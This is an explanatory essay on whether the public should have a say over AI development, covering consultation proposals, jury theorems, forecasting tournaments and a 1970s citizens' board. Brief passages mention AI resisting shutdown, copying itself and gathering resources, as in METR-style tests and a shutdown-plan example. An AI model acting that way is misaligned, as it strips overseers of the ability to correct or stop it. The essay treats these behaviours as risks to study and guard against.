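A claim to influence a decision is weaker than a veto, so people can have a say in AI development even though eight billion people will never all agree. A town can fairly build a flood barrier that some residents oppose, provided they had a chance to argue and vote against it. If AI development required unanimous consent, one person could stop it forever. The same requirement would also prevent a pause on AI, because some people would object to that too.

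Landemore thinks it is now practical to consult a large part of humanity. She proposes that AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do. This could produce draft principles within months, which people would then revise in slower discussions online and in person. Anthropic has already used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 of its users in 159 countries in one week.

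Landemore accepts that chatbot users may not represent humanity and that AI models may distort what people say. She cites an investigation by The Economist that found some models were more secular or more individualist than any society on Earth. The companies would also be running a consultation about their own future. She answers that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations built on these documents and corrected the exclusion. This is a good reason to start with an imperfect consultation on most subjects, but not to rely on one for a decision that could lead to extinction, which would leave no later generations to correct it.

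Another objection is that elected governments already represent the people exposed to the risk. If a parliament debated the danger openly and then voted to allow superintelligence, its citizens would have had much of the influence that supporters of a right to a say want for them. But no parliament has done this, so companies are making the decision by default. Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas also argue, in *We need to democratize AI*, that governments are slow and their regulation is always behind.

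Elections give voters little influence over any single issue. Few American voters rank AI among their top issues, so a candidate's victory is weak evidence of what they want done about extinction. The same is true of fisheries and food labels, and people don't generally demand a separate vote on those, so this alone doesn't show that elected representation is inadequate for AI. But voters can usually replace a government that makes a bad decision, and the next one can try to undo it. A permanent loss of control over AI couldn't be undone this way. Representation therefore provides less protection than usual, which is a reason to get clear public support before taking the risk. It also provides none to the many people whose governments don't hold free elections.

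### Patients, future generations and other countries

Delaying AI also harms people, who may have had no more say in the decision than anyone else. A cancer patient might die because voters postponed a technology that would have cured her. She has as strong a claim to a say as a healthy person who fears extinction. The argument from consent supports listening to both, and it doesn't guarantee that the cautious side will win.

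Some people would say that exposing a person to danger differs importantly from failing to provide her with a cure. This is a reason to give extra weight to the person who fears extinction, but it can't justify ignoring the patient, especially if a law forbids the research that would save her. A better reply is that a patient who tries an experimental drug usually risks only her own life. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* similarly says that the risks from AI, unlike a drug's side effects, are global. If a superintelligence might kill everyone, patients can't accept that danger just for themselves.

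*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* also replies to people who want to hurry for the sake of humanity's distant future, and who claim that each year of delay puts another galaxy out of reach. If there were a billion galaxies to reach, a year's delay would lose a billionth of that future, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of losing everything by more than one in a billion. This is a strong reply to anyone who cares mainly about the distant future, but it doesn't answer the patient, who will die long before anyone reaches another galaxy.

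Being unable to consult future generations is no reason to leave out people alive now. Parents and courts make decisions for babies, who can't be consulted either, and people expect them not to gamble with the baby's life. People alive today could act as guardians for future generations in the same way. A guardian would normally prefer a choice that later generations could reverse, such as pausing AI development, to one that risks extinction. However, a pause lasting centuries would deprive many generations of cures, so a guardian shouldn't assume that waiting is always the safe choice.

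The hardest objection to answer is that one country's voters would decide for everyone else. Most of the leading AI companies are in the United States and China. A referendum in California would involve far more people than a decision by a few executives, but it would give Kenyans no influence and so wouldn't meet their claim to a say.

A country acting alone has much more justification for refusing to build superintelligence than for approving it. If Americans vote to build it, they put Kenyan lives at risk, so approval would need some form of international agreement. Voting against it doesn't expose people in Kenya to any danger from an American superintelligence, although Kenyans may lose some benefits and a less careful country may take the lead. Landemore suggests reporting the results of a global consultation by region, since people in the West may care most about privacy and people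 in Africa and India about development and control over their own data.

### Cremer and Kemp's criticism of the field

Researchers who study existential risk have also been accused of making decisions for everyone else. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argues that the field reflects the values of a narrow group. Cremer and Kemp worked in the field themselves, at university centres in Oxford and Cambridge.

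They describe the field's most influential outlook as "techno-utopian" and say it combines three beliefs: that technology should help people become something better than human (transhumanism); that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, however many people share it (total utilitarianism); and that the effects of our choices on the very distant future can matter more than their effects on people alive today (strong longtermism).

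This outlook affects what counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom's early definition of existential risk included a permanent failure to reach advanced technology, so a billion years of fair and sustainable life without much technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe, just as extinction in a nuclear war would. Cremer and Kemp think most people would find this strange, and they are surely right.

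Cremer and Kemp's evidence that the outlook is rare is weaker. They cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the broad family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association in which 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men. Neither survey measured what existential risk researchers believed. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that many publications in the field don't endorse the whole outlook, and that an unpopular view can still be correct. They worry about relying on one unusual view when so much is uncertain.

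*Democratising Risk* also objects to the field's dependence on a few very rich donors and to its growing influence on governments. The 2024 version adds that the field is aligned with the interests of elites who contribute to the danger themselves.

Cremer and Kemp make several proposals.

- Researchers should study the causes of catastrophe and extinction separately from the ethical questions of how bad extinction would be and what sort of future is best.
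- They should state their moral and factual assumptions openly, and learn from fields such as climate science that have better methods of assessing risk.
- The field should recruit people with more varied backgrounds and beliefs.
- Citizens should deliberate on its policy recommendations and approve them before governments act.

Cremer and Kemp expect the last of these to block extreme measures. Their main example of such a measure is a proposal that Bostrom discussed for a world in which individuals could easily destroy civilisation. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, so that officials could prevent an attack. Cremer and Kemp point out that Bostrom published this in a policy journal with a list of policy implications, which makes it harder to read as only a thought experiment.

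Their criticism is weaker when the aim is to prevent extinction. They accept that most people would want to avoid extinction, whatever else they value, and Shulman and Thornley count only people alive now in their case for preventing catastrophes. The criticism is stronger when researchers decide which futures count as disasters or which freedoms people should give up to avoid them.

The proposal for public approval also needs limits. If AI safety research had needed majority support in 2014, it would probably have received very little money, because hardly anyone had heard of the problem. And if researchers had to wait for citizens' approval before advising a minister, the minister would hear only from company lobbyists. A more reasonable rule would let researchers study and recommend whatever they like, but require public approval for measures that impose serious risks or restrictions on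 everyone.

Cremer and Kemp complained in 2021 that the field favored research on making advanced AI safe over stopping or delaying its development. That is less true now. The Future of Life Institute, for example, has since called for a ban on superintelligence that would not be lifted without public support.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, supported the Statement when it appeared on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the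 signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. By July 2026 the Statement had 71,390 signatures.

The two conditions roughly match the split between facts and values. Scientists would judge whether people could build superintelligence safely, and the public would decide whether to have it. Either group could keep the ban in place. Even if every computer scientist agreed that superintelligence was safe, the public could refuse it because they didn't want machines to do all the important work.

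The Statement doesn't define "strong public buy-in". The number of signatures can't measure it, since they come from fewer than one in 100,000 people worldwide, all of whom chose to sign. A reader commenting on *Statement on Superintelligence*, a forum post by plex (2025), quoted a poll by the Institute in which only 5 per cent supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development, while 64 per cent thought the development of superhuman AI should wait for proof of safety. Zvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, presents the 64 per cent as agreement with the Statement. But people who want proof of safety are endorsing something close to the scientific condition, and may not think that the public should have a veto as well.

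There are several ways to test for public support, and none of them is sufficient alone.

| Possible test | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A large majority in polls | Quick and cheap to repeat in many countries | Answers depend on wording, and respondents may know little |
| A vote in an elected legislature | Representatives take responsibility for a specific law | Few voters chose them because of AI |
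| A national referendum | Voters decide directly | It covers only one country |
| Citizens' assemblies in many countries, followed by referendums | People hear evidence before they vote | It is slow, and some governments would refuse |

Whatever the method, people would need to know what they were approving. Most would say yes to "Do you support safe superintelligence?", but their answers would reveal almost nothing. A fair question would describe a particular plan, who would control the system, how ordinary people would benefit, and the range of risk estimates from independent scientists. A narrow majority would not really be "strong" support, so the threshold should probably be about two-thirds, and support should last longer than one advertising campaign. The vote should also come before a company has built the system, because people aren't giving consent if they can only accept a system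 that already exists.

The Statement requires strong support for lifting the ban but not for imposing it, and critics can fairly ask why. Only about half the people in Politico's six-country poll supported a pause. If building superintelligence and banning it each needed two-thirds support, they might both fall short, so there has to be a default. The best argument for making the ban the default is that people could lift it later. This argument is weaker if a ban would lead to many deaths or be very hard to end, so the ban should come with regular votes on whether to keep it.

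## Whether wide participation makes collective judgement better or worse

Even if people have a right to a say over AI, they may use that right badly. If millions of non-specialists help to judge how dangerous AI is, their mistakes might cancel out, or most people might make the same mistake. Mathematicians and political theorists have long argued about which is more likely, and forecasting tournaments now provide some evidence.

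### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for large groups is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. He considered a vote between one right answer and one wrong one. If all the voters have the same chance of being right, this chance is above 50 per cent, and they make their mistakes independently of one another, then the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100 per cent as the group grows.

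If three voters are each right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are. The chance of this is

0.55³ + 3 × 0.55² × 0.45 = 57 per cent.

With 101 voters, at least 51 must be right, so the chance is

Σ C(101, k) × 0.55ᵏ × 0.45¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 51 to 101,

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of 101. This comes to about 84 per cent. But if each voter is right only 45 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 16 per cent of the time, and adding voters makes things worse.

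| Voters | Each right 55% of the time, independently | Each right 45% of the time, independently | All copy one source that is right 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 55% |
| 3 | 57% | 43% | 55% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% | 55% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | under 0.1% | 55% |

People rarely copy each other completely, but even a little copying makes their collective judgement much less accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) mentions a model in which each voter has some chance of copying an opinion leader and otherwise judges independently. The next table shows the model's results for 101 voters, including the leader, each of whom is right 55 per cent of the time.

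| Chance that each voter copies the leader | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0% | 84% |
| 10% | 73% |
| 20% | 59% |
| 50% | 55% |

If each voter has a one in five chance of copying, the group is only slightly better than one person.

A secret ballot doesn't solve this problem, because people who never speak to each other may still have read the same misleading article. Suppose the shared evidence points to the right answer on 70 per cent of questions, and each voter gets those questions right 60 per cent of the time. On the other 30 per cent the evidence is misleading, and each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time. A single voter is then right 54 per cent of the time overall, while the majority of a million voters is right 70 per cent of the time. Adding another million voters wouldn't improve that result, because a group "cannot beat the facts", as the Stanford Encyclopedia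 of Philosophy puts it.

### Which case AI risk resembles

The question of whether superintelligence would cause a catastrophe if someone built it by 2050 has a right answer, even though nobody can look it up, so the jury theorem could apply to it. Whether governments should ban superintelligence depends partly on values, and philosophers disagree about whether questions of value have right answers.

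Nobody knows if people are right more than half the time about a danger like this one, since no similar case has ever been settled. But their opinions aren't independent. Most people who have heard the argument for existential risk heard it from the same few scientists and executives, and many picture it through the same few films. Chatbots may make opinions even less independent. When researchers questioned language models about extinction, the models' answers varied far less than those of human experts, so people who ask chatbots may end up with nearly the same opinion.

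On the overall probability of extinction, the public is probably more like voters who copy a few sources than like Condorcet's independent voters. AI researchers often work together, so their judgements are not fully independent either, though the problem is milder among them.

Wide participation should help more with narrower questions on which people have their own evidence. If a thousand teachers in different towns report whether their schools still overrule the software that grades pupils, they are mostly describing separate events. Their reports could reveal a gradual loss of control that nobody at an AI company would see.

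### Diversity and ability

In 2004 the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page argued that a group of people who think differently can do better than a group of the most able individuals. They studied how people search for solutions, which is different from voting on an answer.

Suppose a committee wants the best plan for shutting down a misbehaving AI system, and the four possible plans score 0, 60, 80 and 100. Amir can improve either of the two worst plans until it scores 80, but no further. Beth thinks exactly as he does. Carla can't improve the two worst plans, but she can turn the plan that scores 80 into the one that scores 100.

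| Who works on the plan | Average final score over the four starting points |
|---|---|
| Amir alone, or Beth alone | 85 |
| Carla alone | 65 |
| Amir and Beth | 85 |
| Amir and Carla | 100 |

Beth is abler than Carla but adds nothing, because she gets stuck wherever Amir does.

Hong and Page proved that, under certain conditions, a large enough group drawn at random from a big pool of problem solvers will almost certainly beat an equally large group of the best ones, because the best tend to think alike. The conditions are demanding. Everyone must be reasonably able and must recognise a better solution on seeing it, and wherever the search gets stuck, somebody in the pool must be able to improve on the result. In their computer simulations, random groups beat groups of the best problem solvers by a small margin.

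Landemore used this result in her 2013 book *Democratic Reason* to argue that the many can be wiser than the few. Nobody knows in advance which political problems will arise or whose way of thinking will help, so she wants to include everyone or, where that is impractical, a random sample. She has since applied similar ideas to AI, discussing on the podcast *Scaling Laws* in October 2026 why decisions about AI's purpose and limits shouldn't be left solely to elected officials, technical experts and companies (Landemore, 2026).

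In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that Hong and Page's theorem has little mathematical content, because its conditions come close to assuming its conclusion. The example above has the same weakness, since Carla succeeds only because the example gives her the skill that Amir lacks. Thompson also thought the simulations showed the benefits of randomness rather than diversity. The philosopher Daniel Singer has defended the original interpretation, but in 2019 he, Patrick Grim and other colleagues found that the result depends on how random the problem is. When skill at one part of a problem carries over to the rest, the most able individuals can do better than a diverse group.

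Thompson seems right that Hong and Page's theorem can't show that a whole electorate will outperform a committee of experts. Their idea is still a good reason to add people who think differently to such a committee, provided these people can contribute something and the other members can recognise it.

These conditions fit the search for flaws in a safety plan much better than they fit estimates of P(doom). Once someone points out that a shutdown plan relies on a cable the AI controls, everybody can see the flaw, but people can't see in the same way that 3 per cent is a better estimate than 10 per cent. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which announced a large survey about AI, for example, readers noticed a mistake in how the researchers had framed one of the questions. One reader published a full explanation, and the Institute revised its report.

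### Rational ignorance

The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that voters often have good reason to stay ignorant. Suppose a better AI policy would be worth 1,000 dollars to a voter, and her vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election. Twenty hours of reading would raise her chance of choosing the better candidate from 55 to 65 per cent. The reading is then worth

1,000 × 0.0000001 × 0.1 = 0.00001 dollars

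to her, or a thousandth of a cent. She would be better off watching television.

This assumes she cares only about herself. If the policy would benefit 300 million people equally and she cares about all of them as much as herself, the reading is worth 3,000 dollars, or 150 dollars an hour. Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan used similar reasoning in 2007 to explain why people vote. Few people are that generous, though, so Downs is probably right that most voters will never study AI closely.

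An ignorant electorate can still make good decisions if the ignorant voters' errors cancel out. Suppose 10,000 people vote, of whom 1,000 are informed and right 60 per cent of the time.

| How often the other 9,000 are right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 50% (they guess at random) | 98% |
| 48% (they lean slightly the wrong way) | 5% |

Ignorance does little harm here unless uninformed people share a bias, in which case even a slight one is disastrous. Downs's argument is therefore most worrying when there is also reason to think that uninformed people lean the same way.

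### Probability neglect

Fear might be such a reason. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people think about how bad it would be and not enough about how likely it is. In one of the experiments he drew on, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid losing 20 dollars or getting a painful electric shock.

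| Outcome | Typical payment to avoid a 1% chance | Typical payment to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing 20 dollars | 1 dollar | 18 dollars |
| A painful shock | 7 dollars | 10 dollars |

The second danger in each row was 99 times as likely as the first, but people would pay less than one and a half times as much to avoid the likelier shock as the less likely one. If people think about extinction the same way, they might demand the same precautions against a one-in-a-million risk as against a one-in-ten risk.

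Neglect of probability is a serious worry for referendums held just after a frightening incident. But the public doesn't seem to be gripped by fear of extinction at the moment. Few voters who expect AI to cause extinction rank AI among their top issues, and campaigners have found extinction a weak message. People also neglect probability when they treat a small risk as zero because nothing brings it vividly to mind. It is therefore hard to predict whether the public will overestimate or underestimate the risk, and this could change quickly after a frightening incident.

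In 2023, specialists' answers to differently worded questions about extinction suggested that wording affects their judgement too. A partial remedy for everyone is to ask about a particular precaution, including its cost and how much of the risk it would remove, so that people have something to weigh against their fear.

### Rule by the knowledgeable

The philosopher Jason Brennan draws a more radical conclusion from voters' ignorance. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he argues that it is unjust to impose laws chosen by voters who don't know what they are doing, just as it would be to imprison a defendant on the verdict of jurors who had ignored the evidence. He thinks a country should give knowledgeable people more power if that would produce better decisions. It might require voters to pass an exam, give some people extra votes, or let a council of experts veto bad laws.

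The mathematics partly supports Brennan. Suppose an expert is right 80 per cent of the time. If two people who are each right 60 per cent of the time join her and all three vote, the majority is right only 74 per cent of the time. But a majority vote of 17 such people without her is right as often as she is, and a majority vote of 101 is right 98 per cent of the time. Whether she should decide alone depends on how many others there are and how independent their mistakes are.

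The philosopher David Estlund grants that some people are more competent than others, but replies that nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt. Anyone excluded could fairly object to being ruled by the rest, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This reply is especially strong for AI. Yann LeCun and Eliezer Yudkowsky might each fail an exam written by the other. 80,000 Hours reviewed forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. Its review, *Shrinking AGI timelines*, says there are "only different groups of experts with different weaknesses".

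Estlund's objection is compatible with giving some people more influence over some technical decisions. A government can let engineers decide how to test an AI system without giving them extra votes on whether to build it.

### How well AI experts know the arguments

Many AI researchers have barely studied the argument for existential risk, though they are the obvious candidates for Brennan's knowledgeable few. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience, about two-thirds of them academics. Roughly one in ten of those invited took part.

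| Concept | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|
| The alignment problem (getting AI to pursue human values reliably) | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI that is more capable than people) | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Logistic regression, a basic statistical method | 2% |

Instrumental convergence is one of the four premises of the usual argument, so a researcher who doesn't know the term may have rejected a simpler version. (The survey's abstract says that only 21 per cent had heard of it, but the detailed results show that 21 per cent knew it at least fairly well.)

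Respondents who knew less about safety research were also less worried. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with its premises.

That is the deficit model again, and the survey gives reasons to doubt it. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was weak, at 0.23, where 1 would be a perfect match. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety, so worry may lead to familiarity instead of the other way round. Field also recruited most of the safety researchers in the sample through a fellowship programme. When respondents read a short passage about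 AI, which for most of them was a warning about advanced technology, their views shifted only slightly, if at all.

Knowing the vocabulary is a poor test of understanding. Most respondents didn't know the term "instrumental convergence", but 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. The most worried respondents knew slightly less than others about ordinary machine learning. An exam on only one of these subjects would therefore exclude people who knew something useful about the other.

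### The tournament of 2022 and the debate that followed

Another way to choose knowledgeable people is by their forecasting record. Superforecasters are people who have predicted near-term events with unusual accuracy. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, brought together 80 of them and 89 experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1 per cent. For a catastrophe, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 20 and 9 per cent.

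About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where existential risk is a common concern, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The experts may therefore have shared sources and assumptions that made their estimates less independent.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more.

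| What AI achieved | Probability experts gave it | Probability superforecasters gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Over all 38 questions, the experts were about as accurate as the other group. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts were further off on the cost of clean hydrogen and the amount of carbon captured from the air. The typical participant was no more accurate than a simple rule predicting that nothing would change.

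A sample of educated members of the public did much worse than either group. Their score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of participants. The participants had months to discuss and revise their forecasts, which may explain part of the gap. Still, this is the best evidence against treating untrained people's forecasts as equal to specialists'.

The results are less helpful for choosing whom to believe about extinction, because accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risks. More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts gave it 9 per cent.

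In April and May 2023 the same organisation tried to find out why the two sides disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking to each other. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined such a catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, which is narrower than the usual definition because it leaves out disempowerment without such a collapse.

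| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 11 sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| 11 worried experts | 25% | 20% |

Even this small change wasn't all due to the discussions. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of the language model GPT-4.

Misunderstanding seems an unlikely explanation, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. They also largely agreed about technology. Both thought there was about a 90 per cent chance that AI would exceed people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The worried experts thought of the large animals that died out after humans arrived. The median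 sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median worried participant expected this in 2045.

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two sides closer. One of the best candidates was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the typical gap only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. But the sceptics said real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would affect them more than theory, so it would be worth asking the same 22 people again after the attack on Hugging Face.

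Both sides also said they would change their estimates substantially if their peers changed theirs. That may be sensible, because a respected colleague's change of mind suggests she has learned something. But it means that even people who have spent 80 hours on a question aren't judging it independently.

The practical disagreement was smaller than the estimates suggest. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that governments should respond to a 1 per cent chance of most of humanity dying just as they would to a 25 per cent chance. Treating the two risks alike resembles the probability neglect that Sunstein warned about, but it can be reasonable if both are far above the level that would justify the precaution.

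### Experts, forecasters and the public in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same questions about AI every few weeks. Its public group started with about 1,400 people, most of them keen participants in earlier studies. The institute weights their answers to match the US population, but they probably think about the future more than most Americans do. The table combines two rounds from April to June 2026, reported in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

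| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage in one event by 2050 (median) | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Year by which AI can do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success (median) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Share expecting AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

Compared with the specialists, the public expected slower progress and thought a major accident much less likely, yet it was gloomier about AI's overall effect. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary people are pessimistic because they exaggerate what AI can do. They may instead doubt that they will share in the benefits. An event that kills 50 people is far less severe than extinction, so these answers don't show that the public would also think extinction less likely than the specialists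 do.

The median expert's estimate of the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 depended heavily on the speed of progress. It was 2 per cent if AI was still just a capable assistant in 2030, and 10 per cent if AI by then could match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work. Experts who say 2 per cent and 10 per cent may therefore agree about the danger of fast progress and disagree only about whether progress will be fast.

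AI progress has already overtaken some of these forecasts. In the spring, people predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a skilled person needs. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already above the public's median and close to the other two.

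A forecast about regulation was also nearly settled early. Experts and superforecasters gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count as restricting an initial release because Anthropic had already released both models.

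The superforecasters have changed their minds the most. In 2022 they were the group most doubtful about AI progress, but by 2026 they expected the eight-hour milestone sooner than the experts did. People with good forecasting records can evidently be wrong about AI for years, but they seem to respond to evidence. The public's forecast of AI's importance to society barely changed between summer 2025 and spring 2026.

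### Pooling estimates

If neither experts nor forecasters can be trusted alone, a committee might combine everyone's estimates, but the result then depends on whom it invites. For example, if five people put the risk at 0.1, 1, 5, 20 and 90 per cent, their average is about 23 per cent. Without the person who said 90, it is about 6.5 per cent.

| Who takes part | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 23.2% | 5% |
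| Everyone except the person at 90% | 6.5% | 3% |
| Everyone except the person at 0.1% | 29% | 12.5% |

As with the ten experts considered earlier, leaving out the most worried person changes the mean much more than leaving out the least worried. The opposite is true of the median, which more than doubles without the least worried person's estimate of 0.1 per cent. A chair who excluded either person for being extreme would decide much of the result in advance.

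The method of averaging matters just as much. The ordinary mean is 23.2 per cent, but the geometric mean, which multiplies the five estimates together and takes the fifth root, is 3.9 per cent. The geometric mean is very sensitive to low estimates. If the most sceptical person said 0.001 per cent instead of 0.1, it would fall to 1.6 per cent, while the ordinary mean would hardly change. An average can also be a figure that nobody believes, as 23.2 per cent is here. A committee should therefore publish the full range of estimates and people's reasons along with any average.

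People at the two extremes of opinion also tend to ask different questions. In the 2023 debate, the worried experts most wanted to know whether researchers would solve alignment, while the sceptics most wanted to know whether AI would seek power and whether lethal technologies would become available. A committee that heard only one side would probably have missed the other side's questions. This is a reason to include both extremes, but not to give them equal time regardless of how few people hold each view. An extreme estimate given without a reason adds very little.

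Pooling improves some forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that in the 2022 tournament, the median of everyone's forecasts was substantially more accurate than a typical individual's, although it was no more accurate than a simple extrapolation of past trends. Those questions were mostly about the near future, and people had different bits of information about them and made different mistakes.

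Much of the uncertainty about extinction comes from things that nobody knows. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts about AI came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Averaging can produce a number between the experts' forecasts, but it can't resolve what all of them are unsure about. On the 80,000 Hours podcast (episode *#200*), Ezra Karger, who helped to run the tournament, said that experts and accurate forecasters "might both be wrong".

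*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, illustrates this kind of ignorance with a die. One side has a star, two are blank, and nobody has seen the other three. The chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from one in six to four in six. If a thousand people who have all seen the same three sides average their guesses, they will get a precise-looking number but know no more about the hidden sides than before. They would learn something if one of them had seen a fourth side, or if the die's maker had to show it to them.

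## How non-specialists take part, and what has come of it

Non-specialists have two main ways to influence decisions about AI. In a democracy, they can vote. A few can also join a citizens' assembly or a smaller panel, which hears evidence and makes recommendations.

| | Assembly or panel | Election or local vote |
|---|---|---|
| What it asks of people | Days or months of hearings, from a few dozen people | A few minutes, from millions of people |
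| Who could capture it | Whoever picks the question, the members or the witnesses | Whoever pays for the advertising, and parties that attach the issue to their own cause |
| What it has changed on AI so far | Some official guidance and an experimental chatbot | Local rules on data centres, and who sits in Congress |

Anthony Downs's argument for staying ignorant is much weaker inside an assembly. If 101 members vote, and each of the others is equally likely to go either way, a member has about an 8 per cent chance of casting the deciding vote. With the earlier figures (a better policy worth 1,000 dollars to her, and reading that makes her 10 percentage points likelier to choose it), the reading is worth

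1,000 × 0.08 × 0.1 = 8 dollars,

which is 800,000 times what it was worth to the ordinary voter. But this assumes that the government does whatever the assembly recommends. If it follows one recommendation in ten, the reading is worth only 80 cents.

### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

In the 1970s, residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, a city of about 100,000 people, judged a new technology called recombinant DNA research. Biologists had recently learned to cut genes out of one organism and insert them into another, and some of them feared that an altered bacterium might escape and spread an untreatable disease. In 1976 Harvard University planned to put a laboratory for moderately risky experiments in an old biology building that had an ant problem. The laboratory would operate at the third of four containment levels defined by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

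Two Harvard scientists, Ruth Hubbard and the Nobel laureate George Wald, opposed the plan, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, sided with them. At public hearings that summer, eminent biologists contradicted each other before the city council. On 7 July the council called for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments, and it later extended the halt. The city manager then appointed eight residents to advise on what to do.

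The chairman was a former mayor who ran an oil business. The others were a nun who worked at a hospital, a physician, a social worker, a structural engineer, a former city councillor, a community activist and a philosopher, Sheldon Krimsky, who later wrote a history of the controversy. None of them did genetic research. The city manager chose them rather than drawing a random sample of the city, and a different manager might have chosen people who were easier to influence.

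The board spent more than 100 hours on the question over about four months. Its members visited laboratories and heard from scientists on both sides. They also staged a debate in the style of a trial, in which supporters and opponents of the research questioned each other. Goldman thought novices rarely get to hear a long exchange like this, in which each side has to answer the other's objections.

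In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing the research, but with more precautions than the NIH required. Laboratories would have to use weakened bacteria for these experiments, train their staff to prevent accidents and monitor whether the organisms survived outside the laboratory. A university's safety committee would need a member from the community, and a new city committee would oversee all the work. The board also wanted the rules to cover private companies, which the NIH's guidelines did not bind. In its report, the board used a version of the argument from consent, writing that the pursuit of knowledge can't justify risks to the public "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks".

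The council turned the recommendations into law the following month, the first such law in the United States. The feared epidemics never came, and the NIH relaxed most of its own rules over the next few years. Biogen, one of the first biotechnology companies, opened laboratories in Cambridge in 1982, and the city became one of the industry's main centres. Clear local rules may have helped attract companies, but having Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology nearby surely helped more.

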